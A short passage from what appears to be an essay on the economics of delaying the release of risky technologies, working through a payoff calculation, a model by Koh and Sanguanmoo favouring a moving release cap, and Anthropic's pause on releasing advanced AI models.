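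The calculation assumes that an immediate release would still cause the full loss. If defenders could make the same progress in time after release, going ahead would be worth 1 + 3 − 0.5 = 3.5, and waiting would be a mistake. Anyone arguing for delay therefore has to show that harm would arrive before the defences, or that a wide release would make them harder to build. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model by letting a harmful technology become safe over time, no faster at large scale than at small scale. The best rule is still a moving cap, with a plan that allows for this progress.

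Anthropic gave a similar reason for pausing the general release of new advanced models, saying that it wanted safety and security measures to keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause gives defenders more time only until a rival releases a model with similar abilities.
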